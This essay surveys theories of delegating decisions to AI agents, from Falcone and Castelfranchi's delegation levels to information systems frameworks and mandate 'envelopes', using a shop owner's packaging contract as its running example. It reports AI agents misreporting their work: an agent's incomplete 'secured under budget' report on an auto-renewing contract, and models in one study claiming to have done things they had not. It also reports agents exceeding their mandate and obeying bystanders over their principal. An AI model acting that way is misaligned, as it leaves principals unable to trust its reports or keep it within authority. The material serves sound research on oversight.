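# Delegating Decisions to AI Agents: Theory, User Input, Critical Reflection and Responsibility

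## Software that acts for its user

Delegating decisions to AI agents means handing them a task along with some of the choices inside it. An *agentic information system*, usually called an AI agent, is software that can plan a task, choose among ways of doing it, and start and carry out actions on behalf of a person or an organisation. It may book a trip, answer email, write and run a program, or buy supplies. In most current products, a language model does the planning. This is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers can connect it to a web browser, a mail account or a payment card.

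People delegated decisions to employees, brokers, lawyers and relatives long before computers existed, and economists, lawyers and philosophers built most of their theories of delegation around those cases. How much of that thinking applies to software is disputed.

### Computing, advising and acting

The owner of a small mail-order shop needs boxes and uses a spreadsheet to add up last year's spending on packaging. The owner chooses the numbers and the operation, leaving no decisions to the program. If the total is wrong, either the owner selected the wrong cells or the program has a bug.

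Now the owner asks a chatbot which of several suppliers looks best, and it recommends one and gives reasons. This is software that advises. It has decided some things the owner never specified, such as how to weigh price against delivery time, but it has changed nothing outside the conversation. The owner can ignore the recommendation, and has to place any order personally.

Finally the owner connects an agent to the shop's email and bank card and tells it to get the packaging. The agent writes to suppliers, compares their quotes, accepts one and pays. This software acts, because it creates a contract and moves money.

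Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research up to August 2026, treat the difference between advice and action as one of authority. Their scale runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to "direct state-changing action". "State" means facts outside the model, such as a bank balance, the files in a folder or the terms a shop has agreed to. In the middle of the scale, the software might draft an order for a person to approve. If that person approves every draft unread, the approval step is less of a safeguard than it looks, because the software is in practice acting rather than advising.

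Software that acts without human intervention is not new. A standing order at a bank moves money every month, but the customer has fixed the payee, the amount and the date, so the bank's software has no decision to make. An agent that buys packaging has to find the suppliers, decide which quotes are comparable, and judge which terms are acceptable. Most of the difficulties arise because the owner hands over this choice of means.

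Mechanically, an agent is a loop. The model picks a next step and issues a command, for example to open a web page or send a message. The surrounding software executes the command and returns the result. The model reads the result and picks another step, and so on until it stops or hits a limit. Zhu and Cai call the surrounding software the *harness*. It includes the agent's memory, the tools it can call, its passwords, its spending limits and any points at which it must wait for a person's approval. They write the whole arrangement as

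S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the actions have their effects, and U the user or institution that hands over the authority.

The notation distinguishes how capable an agent is from how much its setup lets it do, which people tend to confuse. Zhu and Cai point out that a model can reason well without having any authority to act, and that someone can give a weak model broad credentials. Whether the shop's agent can commit the shop to a contract depends on the accounts the owner connected and the limits in the harness, not on how well the model reads contracts.

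### Principal, delegate and mandate

The *principal* is the person or organisation that hands over a task to be done on their behalf. The *delegate* is the party that takes it on. Economists and lawyers usually call the delegate the "agent", which is confusing when "AI agent" is also the name of a product and the delegate may instead be an accountant or another company. Software can be called a delegate whether or not it understands anything or has intentions, because the word describes only its role in the arrangement.

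Delegating means, roughly, making what another party will do part of one's own plan. Some information systems researchers now describe people as delegating to software, where their field used to describe people as using it.

The *mandate* is what the principal has authorised: the goal, the limits, and the data, money and permissions that the delegate may use. Principals rarely write all of this down. The shop owner types a sentence, connects a mail account and a payment card, and leaves out the rest, partly because most of it seems too obvious to mention.

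An agent's mandate is different from its access. An agent that holds the shop's card details can pay for anything the card will cover, even though the owner meant it to pay only for boxes. Anyone can check an agent's access by looking at its settings, but establishing its mandate takes interpretation, because the mandate depends on what the owner said, what the owner could reasonably expect the agent to infer, and perhaps on what people in that trade normally take for granted. An agent may be able to do things that nobody authorised, or it may have instructions to pay but no card. The first mismatch is more worrying, since an agent without a card can only fail or ask for one.

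Other parties are involved besides these two. The company that built the agent usually runs it on its own computers. A supplier is the other party to the purchase. In a larger firm, an employee who is not the principal may monitor the agent and approve its actions on the principal's behalf. Zhu and Cai also distinguish affected people and institutions, who may bear the consequences of an agent's actions without having delegated anything, and who therefore need their own ways to find out, object and get redress.

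### Personal agents in late 2026

Meta was one of two large companies that brought agents of this kind to consumers in the autumn of 2026. It launched Muse on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half.

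OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agents, called Dots, on 29 September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that every Dot runs on a separate computer in the cloud, where it can use a browser, and that it works with over 4,000 apps. A Dot keeps working after the user closes the chat and asks for approval before sensitive actions. At first, OpenAI offered Dots to individuals only on its $100-a-month plan. On 2 December, it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month and extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

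Both products act through accounts that the user connects. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on the access its user gives it. Both products can reach a user's email, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). Many of those 10 million people may have set up Muse but delegated little to it. Some are spending money, though. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand was high enough for Meta's chief executive to have the payments company Stripe raise its credit limits. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. The company that runs the buyer's delegate would then earn money from the seller, and a shop owner would want to know if a human purchasing assistant had a similar arrangement.

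The most widely cited measure of what such agents can do is the *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In March 2025 the best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report rapid progress since then in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Their November update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models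 remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, though people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

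A model may succeed consistently on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A principal deciding whether to delegate a task therefore can't tell which group it belongs to from a record of success on other tasks of the same length.

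Another limit of METR's time horizons matters more for the shop. The tasks behind them come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success that a computer can check. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers with little prior context, whereas ordinary work relies on earlier conversations and tacit knowledge. Buying packaging is a short task by METR's measure, and probably an easy one. But the owner's dislike of certain kinds of contract is tacit knowledge, which an agent can't acquire by getting better at self-contained tasks.

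The evidence from messier work is less encouraging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The two models in the title were the strongest on Epoch's own index of capabilities. The result suggests that high scores on well-specified tasks do not guarantee work that an employer would accept. It does not show that an agent cannot find a supplier, since ordering boxes is surely easier than most of what a research group does.

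### The packaging contract

Suppose the shop owner tells an agent to secure the year's packaging for under $2,000 and gives it access to the shop's email and card. The agent collects quotes and finds one well below the limit, which is low because the contract renews automatically unless the customer cancels in time. The agent signs, pays, and reports that it has secured the year's packaging under budget. The owner would have refused that contract and would gladly have paid somewhat more for one that didn't renew automatically.

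On a plain reading, the agent did what the owner asked. Nothing malfunctioned, nobody hacked the agent, it did not invent a supplier, and its report was true but incomplete. A better model might have checked with the owner about the renewal, but a diligent human assistant on their first day might also have signed.

The owner specified a result and left the means open. The terms of a contract seem to be part of the means, which would put the renewal within the agent's mandate. But "for the year" could describe how much packaging the shop needs, or it could limit how long the shop is bound. The $2,000 limit is also ambiguous. The agent respected it as a cap on this year's spending, but may well have broken it as a cap on the shop's total commitment, since a contract that keeps renewing has no fixed total. The owner probably never considered which of these was meant, so there may not have been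 a correct interpretation for the agent to find.

The owner also needed some way to tell that this output, a signed contract and a cheerful message about it, deserved a closer look than the dozens of harmless ones. Reading every contract in full would have used up the time that delegating was meant to save, but reading none meant relying on the agent to judge what was important. An approval step before signing would have helped only if the owner used it well. If the agent had shown a one-line summary with the price and delivery dates, and the owner had pressed "approve", the decision would formally have been the owner's, but the renewal clause would still have gone through.

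Somebody has to answer for the contract. The supplier offered ordinary terms and received an acceptance from the shop's email address. The owner never agreed to a renewal, but did connect the card and write the instruction. The company that made the agent built software that accepts such terms without asking, but it had never heard of the supplier or the shop. The agent chose the contract but has no money to pay for a second year. The owner could also owe the supplier for that year without having done anything most people would call wrong.

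## What delegation is

Whether the shop owner delegated accepting a renewing contract, or only buying boxes, depends on what delegation means. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, developed a theory of delegation between 1998 and 2001 for researchers who build systems in which several programs, or programs and people, work together. *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) explains why the field needed one. An agent was commonly defined as something that performs a task on behalf of someone else, and "on behalf of" means little without an account of delegation.

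### Putting someone else's action in a plan

Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), start from a principal A who needs or likes an action of a delegate B and includes it in A's own plan. They write this as

Delegates(A B x), where x = (α, g).

The task x pairs an action α with a goal g, the state of the world that the action should produce. Anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that would produce it, perhaps without knowing which. The shop owner who asked for a year's packaging therefore delegated some act of contracting, whether or not the owner thought about contracts, but not necessarily every contract that would have produced boxes.

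In *weak delegation*, A exploits something that B is going to do anyway. A shopkeeper may leave the snow on a shared path because the café next door always clears it. The café's staff need not know. All the conditions concern the shopkeeper's state of mind:

- A has x as a goal.
- A believes that B has the power to achieve x.
- A believes that B will achieve x in time and, if B is the kind of thing that has intentions, that B intends to.
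- A prefers to achieve x through B.
- A has the goal that x come about through B.
- Because of that goal, A also aims not to do x personally.

Falcone and Castelfranchi treat the first four as trust and the last two as the decision to rely on B. One can occur without the other, as when someone trusts a colleague to lock up but goes back to do it anyway.

*Strict delegation* rests on an agreement. A requests or orders x, and B accepts, taking on the goal because it is A's and for as long as it is. A and B then mutually believe everything in the list above, meaning that each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. They also mutually believe that B believes it can achieve x, knows that A wants x, intends to achieve it, and is *socially committed* to A to do so. The café has made no such commitment, so the shopkeeper has no grounds for complaint if it stops clearing the snow.

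Longin and Nguyen argue in *Delegation as a communicative act* (2009) that weak delegation is only reliance. They treat delegating as a speech act, an act performed by communicating, like ordering or promising. On their account, the principal intends the delegate to do the action, thinks this is possible, and intends to communicate both the reliance and a permission. The principal must have the authority to give that permission, and the delegate must not already have it. For example, a mechanic has no permission to open a car's hood until the owner asks for a repair. In a stronger version, the principal imposes an obligation, as when a company president sends an employee to a press meeting.

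They complain that Falcone and Castelfranchi leave the communicative side implicit. This seems a little harsh, since strict delegation includes a request and an acceptance. Their condition about permission is useful because it explains why people usually delegate to an agent and authorize it in one step. But it looks too strong as a general requirement. Anyone may look up train times, so under it, asking a colleague to do so would not count as delegation.

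Their logic also has an axiom that agents do everything intentionally, so nobody could rely, in their technical sense, on a thing without goals of its own. Falcone and Castelfranchi explicitly allow the basic form of delegation to a "non cognitive agent", which makes their definition easier to apply to software when people disagree about whether it has intentions.

### Open and closed delegation

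In *closed delegation*, the principal specifies every action and the delegate executes them. In *open delegation*, the principal specifies an abstract action, or just a result, and the delegate works out the rest. Most tasks fall between these extremes. The principal can also leave open whether to act. If the instruction is "reorder boxes if it seems necessary" rather than "reorder boxes when fewer than 200 are left", the delegate has to decide what condition calls for a reorder.

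People leave tasks open to save effort, or because they lack the skill to plan them. Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on a third reason, which is that people don't know enough about the world. On Monday the owner cannot know which supplier will have stock on Thursday, so a full specification would be either impossible or wrong. They add that some openness always remains, because any autonomous delegate has to monitor and adjust its actions.

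Open delegation of a practical action also involves searching for a plan, applying it and sometimes choosing between alternatives. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that B has *discretion* over x when A has delegated some decision about x. Open delegation can therefore transfer decisions without anyone mentioning them. It can also leave nobody with a view of the whole plan. Suppose the shop's lease ends in the spring. The owner knows about the lease and the agent knows the contract terms, but neither fact looks like a problem on its own.

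Plans usually also include actions that check whether other actions worked. The principal can do the checking, leave it to the delegate, give it to a third party such as a bookkeeper, or drop it. This choice can be implicit. The shop owner never made one explicitly, so the agent reported on its own success by default.

A delegate has more autonomy when the principal specifies less, hands over more decisions and checks less. In *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (2001), Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that either party can raise or lower this autonomy. A principal who has lost trust may take decisions back. A delegate may return a decision it doubts it can make well, as the owner would have wanted when the renewal clause turned up.

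### Helping too much

A delegate that understands its principal's goal can do something other than what the principal asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help. To see how they differ, suppose the owner had given a narrower instruction, to sign the cheapest one-year packaging contract.

| Level | What the delegate does | In the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal help | Exactly what the principal delegated | Signs the cheapest contract |
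| Overhelp | More than that, without changing the plan | Signs it and also orders packing tape |
| Critical help | Achieves the result by a different plan | Places four quarterly orders instead |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and does more | Places the quarterly orders and also orders tape |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the principal overlooked, without doing the delegated action or fully achieving its result | Buys three months' boxes, because the lease ends in the spring |

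In *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (2000), they also discuss *sub help*, where the delegate does less than the principal delegated.

Every level above literal help involves an apparent conflict, because A wants B to do one thing and B is doing another. The conflict is usually resolved because B means to help and A has often *entitled* B to take the initiative, meaning that both know A is committed not to object. When A does object, the reason may be poor coordination; for example, the owner may have already ordered tape. The owner may also know something about the results that the agent doesn't, such as that this supplier's quarterly deliveries always come late. Or A may object because B has exceeded their role, as an assistant does by rewriting the purchasing plan, even if the new plan is better.

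In these conflicts, the delegate means well. Falcone and Castelfranchi exclude delegates with their own interests, so their theory doesn't cover a shopping agent whose maker takes a fee from the seller, as Meta plans to do with Muse.

They accept that initiative has a drawback, since a more intelligent and autonomous delegate is more likely to return something the principal didn't expect. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) worry more about agents that show too little initiative. They borrow the term *zone of indifference* from organization theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For current models, they write, this zone includes nearly any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. They want agents to stop and challenge a request when the context makes it ambiguous.

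A delegate can propose a different plan without carrying it out, which makes the two worries easier to reconcile. A message saying that the cheapest contract renews automatically takes the owner a minute to read. Substituting four quarterly orders without telling the owner could be much harder to undo. *Towards trustworthiness and transparency in social human-robot interaction* describes a robot that chooses among these levels of help for each task, using a model of its user and an estimate of its own skill. If the model of the user is wrong, the robot may choose the wrong level.

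### Use, automation, advice and outsourcing

When the shop owner adds up a column in a spreadsheet, the owner does the adding and the spreadsheet is a tool. This is *use*, and Baird and Maruping later built an information systems framework on the contrast between use and delegation. The boundary is blurry, since someone could describe the spreadsheet as a delegate with a very small task. Tomašev and colleagues normally reserve the word "delegation" for tasks too complex for a simple subroutine.

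*Automation* means that a machine does the work, no matter who made the decisions. A standing order at a bank is both automation and closed delegation. *Taking advice* leaves the final choice with the person who asked for it.

*Outsourcing* is closest to what Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, calls the institutional notion of delegation. The principal gives the delegate part of a plan, along with powers, resources and some duty that used to be the principal's, as a firm does when it outsources its packing to a contractor. The shop's agent received powers and resources (an email account and a card), but it is harder to say whether it received a duty.

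*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) ties delegation to a revocable mandate that someone holds over the agent. It distinguishes this from ownership, the power to keep the agent running or shut it down. For example, OpenAI can switch off a Dot, while the Dot's user can withdraw its authority to act. By Ferreira's test, the café that clears the snow is nobody's delegate, because the shopkeeper has no mandate to revoke.

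Some cases show where these definitions disagree.

A shop owner wants the shop at 19 degrees, believes the thermostat can and will keep it there, prefers this to adjusting the boiler by hand, and leaves the boiler alone. This satisfies every condition of weak delegation. Ferreira denies that a thermostat is an agent, since it only reacts. Falcone and Castelfranchi can include it and still distinguish it from delegates with more open tasks, because the owner fixed the temperature and left it nothing to choose. Weak delegation is such a broad category that knowing how open a task is is much more informative than knowing that it was weakly delegated.

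**A recommendation feed.** Someone who opens a feed to learn what happened in town today, and looks nowhere else, has delegated the selection of news, though the delegation is weak and very open. Someone who scrolls out of boredom may have no plan that includes the ranking, and in that case has delegated nothing. The software decides what both people see, so its behavior alone doesn't show whether someone has delegated.

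People can delegate a decision to software that has no authority to act. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot for a paragraph on the size of a market, to use in a report. If the analyst checks the figures and then decides what to write, the chatbot has given advice. But an analyst who pastes the paragraph in unread has delegated both the writing and the judgment that the figures are right, and nobody checks them. This is delegation even though the chatbot has no access to the report and takes no action outside the conversation.

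The packaging contract case was open delegation of a result, so the delegation included accepting the terms. The agent gave something close to literal help. If it had also replied "I'll take care of it" when it received the instruction, that would have sounded like the acceptance that strict delegation requires.

### Can software accept a task?

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen (2026) draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl to argue that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. A theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, is in his view a causal theory, so language models lack one and therefore cannot perform speech acts. Accepting a task is a speech act, so if he is right, an AI agent cannot accept a task, and its reply is text that the owner mistakes for an acceptance.

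Falcone and Castelfranchi's own theory provides some basis for this argument, since mutual belief requires each party to have beliefs about the other's beliefs. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), their later work on mixed groups of people and machines, holds that artificial agents need a theory-of-mind capacity to take part in such groups.

The argument's weak point is its premise about causation. An agent that finds the cause of a crash by changing one line of the program and running it again at least behaves as though it can reason about causes. Tiehen could answer that such behavior isn't understanding, but then the argument depends more on a contested idea of understanding than on anything specific to delegation.

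The usual reply treats a commitment as a public status rather than a state of mind. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) uses a definition from multi-agent research, in which a debtor owes a creditor an action within a time window once some condition holds, unless something releases the debtor. This definition requires no belief or intention, so it applies easily to software. If the shop's agent says "I'll cancel before the contract renews", the agent is the debtor, the owner is the creditor, and the window closes on the cancellation date.

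Tang and colleagues call such a promise *empty* if nothing in the agent's tools or setup could carry it out. For example, an agent that has no scheduler and runs only when its user writes to it will not be running on the cancellation date. They tested models on 293 requests for things like reminders and callbacks. With no tools and no information about their own setup, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses, by making empty promises or claiming to have done things they hadn't. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which also graded the answers, failed in only 4.4%, mostly because it declined or asked a question instead of promising. Even when a suitable tool was available, every model sometimes made a promise without using the tool.

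An agent that makes a promise also has to recognize who can release it from that promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports on models in a simulated workplace chat. Smaller models kept acting on a promise after the person they had made it to released them from it. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all of them resumed a promise when a bystander told them to. Giving the agent a ledger of its promises and an explicit rule about who may release it from them corrected much of this. So the functional kind of commitment looks achievable, but developers have to build it in.

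Institutional versions of delegation put the commitment in a shared record. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this record tracks a delegated task from request and acceptance through progress reports to evidence of completion. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) defines commitment as an externally observable obligation that both people and AI agents can have, but leaves legal responsibility with the people and organizations behind the agents. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats commitment as a standing that people confer on one another, and therefore as something that can't be found inside a machine.

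Longin and Nguyen's (2009) objection is that public concepts such as commitment are only the outward expression of inner states. If so, a ledger entry with no belief or intention behind it would express nothing.

Acceptance in the functional sense serves most of the owner's purposes. It establishes what the agent should do and by when, and lets the owner check whether the agent can do it. An AI agent can be a party to strict delegation in that sense. But it has nothing to lose if it breaks its word, so an owner who wants compensation has to get it from another source. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, sees a dilemma here: either chatbots do not really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

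### Delegation envelopes

A principal can also write the mandate precisely enough for software to enforce it, regardless of what the agent understands. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a *delegation envelope*, a set of actions that the principal has authorized in advance. The agent acts within the envelope, asks at its boundary, and outside it either escalates the decision to someone with authority or abstains.

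Four "contracts" define the envelope. They set out what the task is, what evidence the agent may rely on, what method it may follow and what it has authority to do. An action a from the set of available actions A belongs to the envelope D only if it passes all four tests:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)},

where σ, ε, π and ι are the tests for task, evidence, method and authority, and ∧ means "and".

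Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must escalate if the flight is international, the fare rises by more than 200 or there is a visa risk. They say that the agent should ask about an increase close to the cap, but their rules let it act alone at 199 and require it to escalate at 201. Anyone who wants the agent to ask near the cap has to define a range for that. The rules leave a gap for a domestic flight in a different cabin for 150 more, which the agent may not book alone but need not escalate.

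The shop owner could write an envelope like this:

- **Task:** boxes in the shop's usual sizes, enough for twelve months.
- **Evidence:** a written quote from this week and the supplier's full terms.
- **Method:** at least three quotes, with a saved copy of each.
- **Authority:** a total commitment of up to $2,000, with no automatic renewal.

Three invented suppliers reply, each with a written quote and full terms.

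| Supplier | Price | Renewal | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ashdown | $1,850 | None | Signs |
| Birch | $1,400 | Automatic | Does not sign; escalates or moves on |
| Calder | $1,700 | Terms are unclear | Asks |

Armesto and Kolb handle unclear cases like Calder's with probabilities. The agent estimates how likely an action is to pass all four tests, and the required probability rises with the severity of the action. If the agent estimates a 0.8 chance that signing Calder's contract passes, and signing requires 0.95, it may not sign. Emailing Calder to ask about renewal might require only 0.6, and the agent can be nearly certain that the email is allowed because a question doesn't commit the shop to anything.

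Armesto and Kolb add a test for whole sequences of actions, because actions that pass individually can break a limit together. For example, two $1,200 contracts would each pass the $2,000 limit but together exceed it.

The envelope also determines which kinds of extra help the owner will accept. The agent could give critical help without asking by placing four quarterly orders totaling $1,900, as long as they met the other conditions. Buying three months' boxes because of the lease would fail the test for the task, so the agent would have to propose it to the owner.

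Other papers formalize the mandate differently. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines types of delegation that an access-control system can enforce, including delegation that expires, covers only certain resources, or needs approval from several principals. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that delegation needs a scope that others can verify and rules for maintaining that scope as the work changes.

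Armesto and Kolb report no experiments, and they acknowledge that an agent which escalates everything is safe but unusable. They also say that writing contracts exposes ambiguity without removing it. The example above works because it includes a line about automatic renewal, which the owner in the original story hadn't thought of. An envelope with only a price limit would have let the agent sign with Birch. A form with a blank "renewal" field might have prompted the owner to fill it in, but only if the form's designer had thought of renewals.

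## The theory of delegation in information systems research

Information systems researchers study how people and organizations work with software, and for most of the field's history they have described this as *use*. In 2021, Baird and Maruping proposed that some software calls for a theory of delegation instead. Falcone and Castelfranchi had defined what it means for one party to rely on another's action, but Baird and Maruping were more interested in how a person and a piece of software come to divide a task and how the outcome affects what the person hands over next time.

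### From use to delegation

Their argument starts with the theories of use that dominate the field, which explain how people use software to reach their goals. These theories treat software as a passive tool with no rights or duties of its own, and assume that the person starts every action.

The next premise is that some software no longer fits this description. It can start actions without waiting for a user, and it isn't always subordinate to one. It can also take on tasks with ambiguous requirements and look for the best outcome under uncertainty. Baird and Maruping call such software an "agentic IS artifact", where IS stands for information system.

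The older theories fit the shop owner's spreadsheet well. A researcher could ask how useful the owner finds it and how often they open it. Those questions would capture little of what matters about the packaging agent, because it works while the owner is doing something else.

Baird and Maruping conclude that delegation better explains the relationship between people and software. In their definition, delegation is a transfer to another party of "rights and responsibilities for task execution and outcomes". People and software can each delegate to the other.

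The premises show that theories of use leave something out, but not that the field needs a theory of delegation rather than a broader theory of use. Baird and Maruping also hold that delegation was always central to how people interact with software, and that researchers overlooked it. If so, the new software only made an old omission harder to ignore, and a standing order at a bank should count as a very small delegation.

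Their definition excludes Falcone and Castelfranchi's weak delegation, since the café that clears the snow anyway receives no right or responsibility from the shopkeeper.

The word "responsibilities" is more problematic. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of terms of service, reports that they treat an agent's actions as an extension of its user's intent. Under these terms, users own the output and are responsible for it, however much the agent did on its own. The terms still assume the view of software that Baird and Maruping reject. Even Svensson and Keller (2024), who apply the framework in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration*, accept that people usually hold the human ultimately responsible.

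Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "responsibility". It can mean having the job of getting something done, which software can take on, at least in the functional sense. It can also mean answering for the result, which the shop's agent can't do. The framework works well enough if "responsibilities" means jobs, but "responsibilities for outcomes" is easily read in the second sense.

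*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* proposes recording responsibility separately for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying it out and putting the result into service. In the packaging case, the owner started the task, the agent carried it out, and nobody approved the contract. This record makes the missing approval easy to see but doesn't settle who should pay for the second year.

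### Kinds of agentic system

Baird and Maruping distinguish four types of agentic system. A *reflexive* system responds to an event in a fixed way, like a filter that deletes spam. A *supervisory* system watches for departures from a norm, such as a stock of boxes that has fallen too low. An *anticipatory* system predicts what someone will need, perhaps by forecasting a rush of orders before Christmas. A *prescriptive* system works out what to do and may then do it, as the packaging agent did.

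These types don't fall into a neat order. The packaging agent chose a supplier and signed a contract, but the owner had to notice that the shop needed boxes.

*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and sets four conditions for it. A system must affect and respond to its environment, operate without direct outside control, adapt, and behave in a goal-directed way. None of these conditions requires beliefs or intentions, so Tiehen's doubts about whether language models have a theory of mind don't bear on whether a system is agentic in this sense.

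They then rate systems on eight dimensions, each with four levels that run from non-agentic to a speculative level of general intelligence. To test the scheme, they used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find real systems, classify them and suggest changes. The structure remained stable across 43 systems, but this result is fairly weak support because the same tool picked the examples and judged how well they fit.

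### What each party brings

In Baird and Maruping's framework, each party has *endowments*, *preferences* and one or more *roles*. The roles are delegator and proxy, which correspond to principal and delegate. Attributes of the task and the situation also affect how the delegation goes.

| Element | Meaning | In the packaging case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endowments | A party's assets and capabilities | The owner knows the shop but has little time; the agent works fast and knows a little about most trades |
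| Preferences | A party's goals and its way of making decisions | The owner dislikes long commitments; the agent pursues the result in the instruction |
| Roles | Delegator or proxy | The owner delegates and the agent is the proxy |
| Task | The actions it requires (cognitive, digital or physical), its complexity, and how easily it divides into parts | Comparing quotes is cognitive, while signing and paying are digital |
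| Situation | Outside incentives, and how stable, observable and controllable the circumstances are | Prices change, and the owner can't see how the agent weighs the terms |

People may decide by intuition, by emotion or by weighing costs and benefits, whereas a language model gets its preferences from training, including on human feedback. Svensson and Keller add that the model can't give much insight into how it decides, even when asked. The owner could ask the agent why it chose that supplier and get a fluent answer with little information about what produced the choice.

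The framework's basic unit is one person and one system, which leaves out the company that built the system. *Implications of Including the Developer in the IS Delegation Framework* (Khumalo and Gharaie, 2023) examines cases from 12 published sources and finds that developers influence a system's attributes, how it evolves and the mechanisms of delegation. It argues that the developer largely defines how much agency the system has. The maker of the shop's agent, for example, decided whether it would ask before signing a contract. If that maker also earns a fee from sellers, its interests may affect what the agent prefers, and a description of only the person and the agent would include that preference but not its source.

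The framework's focus on pairs is even less suited to larger arrangements, such as Uber's, in which many algorithms distribute rides among many drivers. *Agentic AI* (Li, Reinhard and Leimeister, 2026) describes research on agentic information systems as moving from pairs to groups of three and then to many agents that pass tasks among themselves. It also finds that this literature mostly leaves memory, tools and reasoning implicit, although these are central to descriptions of current AI agents. Their absence is unsurprising in a framework from 2021, and its general terms can cover them. A payment tool, for example, is a capability and so belongs among the agent's endowments. But the framework doesn't address more specific questions, such as whether the agent can still see last month's instructions.

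### Appraisal

The framework has three mechanisms of delegation. In *appraisal*, a party assesses the other's endowments, often by comparing them with its own. The assessment may be based on feeling or reasoning, and it changes as the two work together.

The shop owner has seen the agent write polite emails and find cheap printer ink, and has no free afternoon to compare box suppliers, so handing over the task looks sensible. But the owner has appraised only the agent's ability to find and buy things. The task also requires the agent to notice terms that this particular owner would refuse, which the earlier purchases didn't test.

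Svensson and Keller interviewed 17 second-year students in Sweden who had used ChatGPT, and in some cases the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, for programming assignments. The students delegated more readily when they expected the software to do well or had seen it do well before. Appraisal went only from student to software. Delegation worked best on subjects the students already knew something about, so people are least able to appraise the software in the areas where they most want help. One student described learning "the hard way" how much time is wasted when the software produces code that the user can't validate.

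Svensson and Keller say that their findings confirm Baird and Maruping's proposition that success makes people more willing to delegate. This confirmation is limited because they coded the interviews only with categories from the framework, so they couldn't have found anything outside it. The interviewer had also taught part of the course. The students' accounts are still useful as descriptions of how people judge a system while working with it.

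A user can also appraise a system carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, studied what happens inside the system after a user delegates a whole task. They added a specific risk, such as a settlement payment, to each of the filings they took from 12 American companies and asked a language model for an investment judgment. They compared this judgment with the one the model gave when neutral text of the same length replaced the risk. They also lengthened the filings with unrelated material, from 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 128,000.

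The disclosure raised the model's probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points in the shortest filings. Its effect became indistinguishable from that of neutral text somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The model could still find the disclosure for all 12 companies at 128,000 tokens when asked about it directly. With more capable models, the effect persisted in longer filings, but Liu and Liu found no evidence that capability removes the problem.

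Suppose the owner tests the agent by asking whether an old contract renews automatically, and it answers correctly. The owner now knows that the agent can find the clause, but may wrongly infer that it will take the clause into account when choosing a supplier. A packaging contract is much shorter than a company filing, but an agent may read it along with weeks of correspondence from several suppliers.

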